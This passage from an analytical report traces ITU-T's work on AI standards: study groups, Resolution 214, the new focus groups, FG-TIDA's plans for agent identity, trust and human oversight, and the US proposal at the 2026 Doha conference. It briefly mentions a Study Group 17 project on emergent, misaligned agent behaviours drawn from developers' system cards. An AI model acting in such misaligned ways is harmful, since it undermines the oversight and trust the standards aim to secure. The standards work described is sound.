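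The comparison is limited because FG-ML5G was only two years old, with two more texts on the way to approval, and because TSB defined AI work broadly. In some of Study Group 12's standards, machine learning was only a tool engineers used to create a formula, and in a Study Group 9 cable television standard it was one component of a larger platform. Even so, the survey shows that study groups could handle AI without preparatory help when the subject was close to what their members already did.

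FG-AI4EE's work also overlapped somewhat with that of Study Group 5, which had created it in May 2019, despite the A.7 rule against duplicating study group work. By January 2020, when the focus group had only just begun to meet, Study Group 5 was drafting its own text on the environmental effects of AI and had given consent to another on using AI to manage data centres.

Study Group 16 had the widest range of AI work, with 12 projects in progress besides its two focus groups. The projects included an interface that responds to users' emotions, AI for controlling civilian drones, and requirements for an AI-equipped "smart class". In 2019 the group completed an architecture for "intelligent visual surveillance systems", which analyze video automatically. These subjects raise questions of privacy and safety that concern the public as much as medical AI does. People outside ITU could freely join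 the discussion of medical AI, but the committee that drafted surveillance standards was largely closed to them. ITU-T admitted outsiders when it needed their expertise, and A.7 does not require it to consider how strongly a standard might affect people who are not members.

Governments could stop a text. At the Rennes meeting in 2024, member states raised concerns about a draft Recommendation on machine vision for civilian drones, and Study Group 16 declined to approve it, deciding instead to continue the work as a technical report, which sets no requirements. It did the same with a draft on remote driving. The study group, which by then had no focus groups left, still started 12 new AI projects at that meeting and began the approval process for six more AI texts.

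## Government mandates, new groups and the dispute over ITU's role

For almost five years after Study Group 13 created FG-ML5G, ITU-T worked on AI without a government resolution on the subject. The study groups relied on their existing mandates, such as future networks or multimedia. Some members wanted a specific mandate for AI. ITU's *Proposals for new Resolution on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gathered their drafts at that year's Plenipotentiary Conference, but the conference did not adopt an AI resolution.

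### Resolution 214

Governments agreed on a text at the next conference, PP-22, which met in Bucharest from 26 September to 14 October 2022. Three weeks before it opened, Canada and the United States submitted a draft, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022), and European governments submitted another. The final text combined the two.

ITU's Resolution 214, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), gives ITU two tasks "within its mandate and core competencies". It should continue its work on AI related to telecommunications and information and communication technologies (ICTs), including studies and training on how AI can make networks more efficient. It should also foster the networks and services that people need to use AI. The Secretary-General must focus ITU's AI work on these tasks,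 cooperate with other UN agencies on uses of AI for development, and report every year to the ITU Council, a smaller body of member states.

The resolution is narrow. Almost every operative clause ties AI to telecommunications or ICTs, and the preamble lists other organizations already working on AI, including UNESCO, the OECD and the joint technical committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC. It also recognizes the World Health Organization's role in e-health and the Food and Agriculture Organization's in e-agriculture. ITU's health and farming groups therefore fit the mandate best as partnerships with those agencies.

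The words "governance", "regulation" and "ethics" do not appear in Resolution 214. Governments neither asked ITU to work on these subjects nor told it not to, which made the later dispute possible.

ITU has since treated the resolution as the basis for all its work on AI. *International Telecommunication Union's Contribution to the priority theme*, a submission to a UN commission, describes ITU's AI programme as guided by Resolution 214, although the programme began in 2017, five years before the resolution was adopted. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) divides the work into three pillars, one of which is "Standards and Policy". Including policy is defensible because the resolution allows ITU to share advice, but the resolution never mentions policy.

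ITU-T's own assembly adopted a resolution on AI in New Delhi in 2024. The United States was again among those that had asked for one. *Standardization activities of the ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector on AI technologies* (2024), by Australia, Canada and the United States, contained a draft that covered only AI "in support of telecommunications/ICTs", the same limit as in Bucharest. The draft also cited a UN General Assembly resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

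Asia-Pacific countries prepared a different proposal, led by a Chinese expert with help from experts from India, Malaysia and Iran. APT's undated *New Res (AI)* gives its purpose as ensuring "Artificial Intelligence safety and trustworthiness in telecommunications/ICTs". Both proposals kept ITU-T within telecommunications, but the first treated AI mainly as a tool for running networks, while the Asia-Pacific one would have made ITU-T partly responsible for the safety of the AI in those networks.

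### Study groups under Seizo Onoe

Seizo Onoe of Japan took over from Chaesub Lee as director in January 2023. Members then made several changes to the study groups, including merging Study Group 9, which handled cable television, with Study Group 16 to form Study Group 21.

Members also wrote standards, including F.748.44 and F.748.77, for assessing foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. They did so directly in study groups, ITU-T's ordinary committees, because FG-AI4H had closed without addressing such models. According to Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI*, the state-backed Chinese academy CAICT, which had supplied a vice-chair for FG-ML5G, leads ITU's work on evaluation.

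The largest recent expansion was in Study Group 17, the committee for security. On 9 April 2026 it created a Question on the security of AI, including AI agents. Agents are programs that interpret a goal, plan the steps and carry them out, often by using other software or other agents. By the end of its June meeting, the group had 25 projects on agents, 17 of them new, according to ITU-T Study Group 17's *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026).

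Some of these projects are far from traditional telecommunications. One examines security flaws in OpenClaw, a framework for building agents, and another covers AI agents in public health services. A third deals with "emergent, misaligned and multi-objective behaviours" and draws on the system cards in which AI developers describe tests of their models.

ITU's *Executive Summary* (2026) records that members accepted 71 of the 78 new projects proposed in June, across all security subjects, but approved no Recommendation on agents. The most advanced related text, on security requirements for AI systems in general, reached "determination", the point in the traditional approval procedure at which a study group judges a draft mature enough to consult member states. Study Group 17 lists that slower procedure as the default for its new AI Question, so standards on agents will generally take longer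 to approve than Y.3172 did.

### The new focus groups

ITU-T also continued to create focus groups. One on AI-native networks, which are designed around AI from the start, began in July 2024 and continues the subject of FG-ML5G. A group on embodied AI, meaning AI in robots and other physical machines, followed in February 2026. Another group works on AI for smart cities.

Chinese organizations are prominent here too. Tech Policy Press reports that the leaders of the embodied AI group are Chinese and that its next host city is Hangzhou. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs Study Group 17 and works for the American company Broadcom, complained that Western executives no longer know what ITU is. Tech Policy Press quotes him as saying of his Chinese colleagues, "they have planned it, they have organized themselves". Since members write the texts, a country that sends many well-prepared experts can greatly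 influence them within the rules.

In June 2026 Study Group 17 created the Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI (FG-TIDA). Its first chair was Debora Comparin of the French company Thales, with Liangliang Zhang of Huawei as vice-chair. By the time ITU (2026) announced the group at the AI for Good summit on 9 July, Amir Banifatemi had joined Comparin as co-chair, and ITU was still choosing the rest of the leadership. Onoe called the group "an open platform", much as Lee had described earlier groups.

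FG-TIDA addresses a practical problem with existing identity systems. Engineers designed them mainly for people and for fixed machines or services, but an agent acts for someone else and may pass part of its task to another agent. If an agent tries to pay a shop, the shop needs to know which agent it is, whom it represents and what that person has allowed it to spend. Even then, the agent may behave in ways its owner did not intend.

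The terms of reference published by ITU therefore treat identity and trust as separate questions. For identity, the group may define a "stack" of layers that includes:

- attestation, identification and authentication, which establish what the agent is and prove it
- authorization and delegation, which set what it may do and on whose behalf
- discovery, which lets agents and services find one another

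The group plans to describe how a system decides to trust an agent, keeps checking that decision against the agent's behaviour, and withdraws trust when necessary. One possible deliverable covers human oversight, including when a person must intervene, what records the system must keep and who is accountable.

FG-TIDA may study a suggestion to adapt X.509 for agents. X.509 is an established ITU-T standard that defines the digital certificates websites use to prove their identity, so ITU-T has a stronger claim to expertise here than it had in health or driving.

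The terms exclude "AI governance" and protocols for agents. These exclusions will be hard to maintain because the annex of possible deliverables includes a framework linking technical controls to "governance structures" and an architecture specifying the protocols that enforce decisions about trust. A rule about when an agent must stop and ask a person is both a technical requirement and a decision about how much freedom the agent should have.

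### Whether the focus group will be faster

FG-TIDA is a useful test of the claim that focus groups speed up standardization, because its parent group was already working on the same subject. The table compares FG-TIDA's plans with the projects open in Study Group 17 by the end of the June meeting.

| Subject | Planned by FG-TIDA | Open in Study Group 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Common definitions for trust and identity | X.dpidm-aAI, terminology and design guidelines for agent identity |
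| Identity | A stack of identity layers for agents | X.aiidm, a data model for agent identity |
| Trust | Frameworks for establishing and revoking trust | X.Max-trust, a trust framework for networks that use agents |
| Assessment | Criteria and metrics for trustworthiness | XSTR.sem-AIA, methods for evaluating agent security |

FG-TIDA's terms repeat the A.7 rule against duplicating study group work, but leave the chairs of the focus group and Study Group 17 to resolve questions of overlap "on a case by case basis". This is practical in a fast-changing field, but it means that a condition for creating a group is negotiated after the group exists. Experts may also have to follow two sets of meetings to influence one standard.

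The focus group gives outsiders easier access than Study Group 17 does. Its terms also require it to consider early which organization, not necessarily ITU, should develop each deliverable further. This should reduce the handover problems that earlier groups had.

ITU-T's work also overlaps with that of other standards bodies. In June, Study Group 17 asked the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's protocols, to map its work on agents against ITU-T's projects and to explore a common identity stack for agents and humans. ITU, ISO and IEC held a summit on AI standards in Seoul in December 2025 and maintain a shared database of AI standards. The database helps experts find existing work, but it does not determine which organization should write the next standard.

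FG-TIDA has started slowly. Study Group 17 held a public workshop on the subject in March 2026 and approved the group in June, but scheduled the group's first meeting for November, in Paris. By comparison, FG-ML5G met within three months of its creation. Taddei said in July that the leaders were "deliberately taking the time to get the foundations right".

FG-TIDA's second meeting is due in Geneva on 19 January 2027, one day before Study Group 17's next full meeting. A.7 requires drafts four weeks in advance, so anything FG-TIDA approves that day will be too late for formal submission to the study group's meeting. Only a text approved by late December, within weeks of FG-TIDA's first meeting, could arrive in time. FG-ML5G took almost 17 months from its first meeting to its first Recommendation. At the same pace, FG-TIDA's work would lead to a standard in about April 2028.

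The terms set no end date beyond the normal A.7 lifetime of 9 to 12 months, but they say the group will explore becoming a permanent "collaboration platform". FG-AI4H had run for four years before Study Group 16 told it to look for such an alternative, so planning for it at the start is an improvement. It also suggests that the founders don't expect to finish within a year.

The Next Web's *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (2026) describes a focus group as "a slow instrument" and predicts that companies will set their own de facto standards first. China has already issued national standards on how agents identify themselves and interact. FG-TIDA's list of possible work includes a study of payment schemes from Mastercard and Visa, so the group expects to start partly from what companies have built.

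The reply, which The Next Web also gives, is that agents from different vendors cannot deal with one another safely without a common way to prove what they are and whom they answer to. This is a good argument for a shared technical standard, but less clearly one for having ITU-T write it, since companies could agree on one elsewhere. ITU-T's advantage is that governments take part, which matters most when an agent's credentials must be valid across borders. Its best chance may be to make successful industry methods compatible with one another and with national identity systems, where starting after industry is less of a disadvantage.

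### The US proposal and the Doha conference

The United States moved to restrict ITU-T's AI work as it was expanding. The next Plenipotentiary Conference, PP-26, met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026 and received six proposals to amend Resolution 214. The consultant Anthony Rutkowski describes them in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution* and calls five of them modest. Those five came from the African Telecommunication Union, the European group CEPT, the Arab States, Australia, and China, India and Viet Nam jointly.

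The US proposal went much further. It would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", remove references to shared concerns, and prohibit ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics. ITU's *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) shows that the US proposal went online on 25 October, 15 days before the conference opened.

Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people in almost every field. If the US meant the term that way, the amended resolution would no longer cover most of ITU-T's AI work, such as predicting network faults. If the US was only renaming AI, the change would have little practical effect.

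The prohibition would matter more. Resolution 214 does not mention governance, regulation or ethics, so ITU has been free to touch on them when a technical subject required it. For example, FG-AI4H wrote texts on the ethics and regulation of medical AI. Under the US amendment, a member could object to similar work as outside ITU's mandate. FG-TIDA already excludes AI governance, so its work on identity could probably continue, but members could challenge its plans for human oversight.

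A limit is defensible because telecommunications experts have no special authority on ethics and other organizations already work on AI principles. The "Standards and Policy" pillar also shows how a technical mandate can widen without a decision by governments. But a complete ban has a drawback, because standards on subjects such as identity or video surveillance involve choices about privacy and accountability even if the committee may not discuss them.

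Rutkowski argues for keeping the resolution and describes the 2022 text as a global consensus on ITU's activities and on shared expectations and concerns. The United States helped write that text and relied on it in its 2024 proposal for New Delhi. A broader US submission, *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), suggests why the country sought change through a resolution. In it, the United States opposed any amendment to ITU's Constitution and Convention, arguing that members could change ITU's policies and direction more efficiently by "more dynamic mechanisms".

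The disagreement over AI did not prevent cooperation on other matters. In Doha, member states re-elected Onoe as director and Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, as Secretary-General. Alexander (2026), a former US official, observes in the commentary *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* that Europe and the Trump administration were working together at ITU despite poor relations elsewhere.

Of the 194 member states, 179 attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, the conference's formal record of decisions. On AI, they agreed to promote its "secure and interoperable use", support international standards and help developing countries build skills, according to Gibson's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026). Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) describes the outcome as an expansion of ITU's AI work. The 2022 resolution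 indeed does not mention security or interoperability, both of which are central to FG-TIDA.

The public record does not show which amendments to Resolution 214 governments adopted. ITU posted the provisional Final Acts on 27 November but restricts them to authorized users, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. The published priorities still refer to AI rather than superintelligence, which suggests that the US did not get its name change. They do not mention governance, regulation or ethics, so they do not show whether governments accepted any part of the prohibition.
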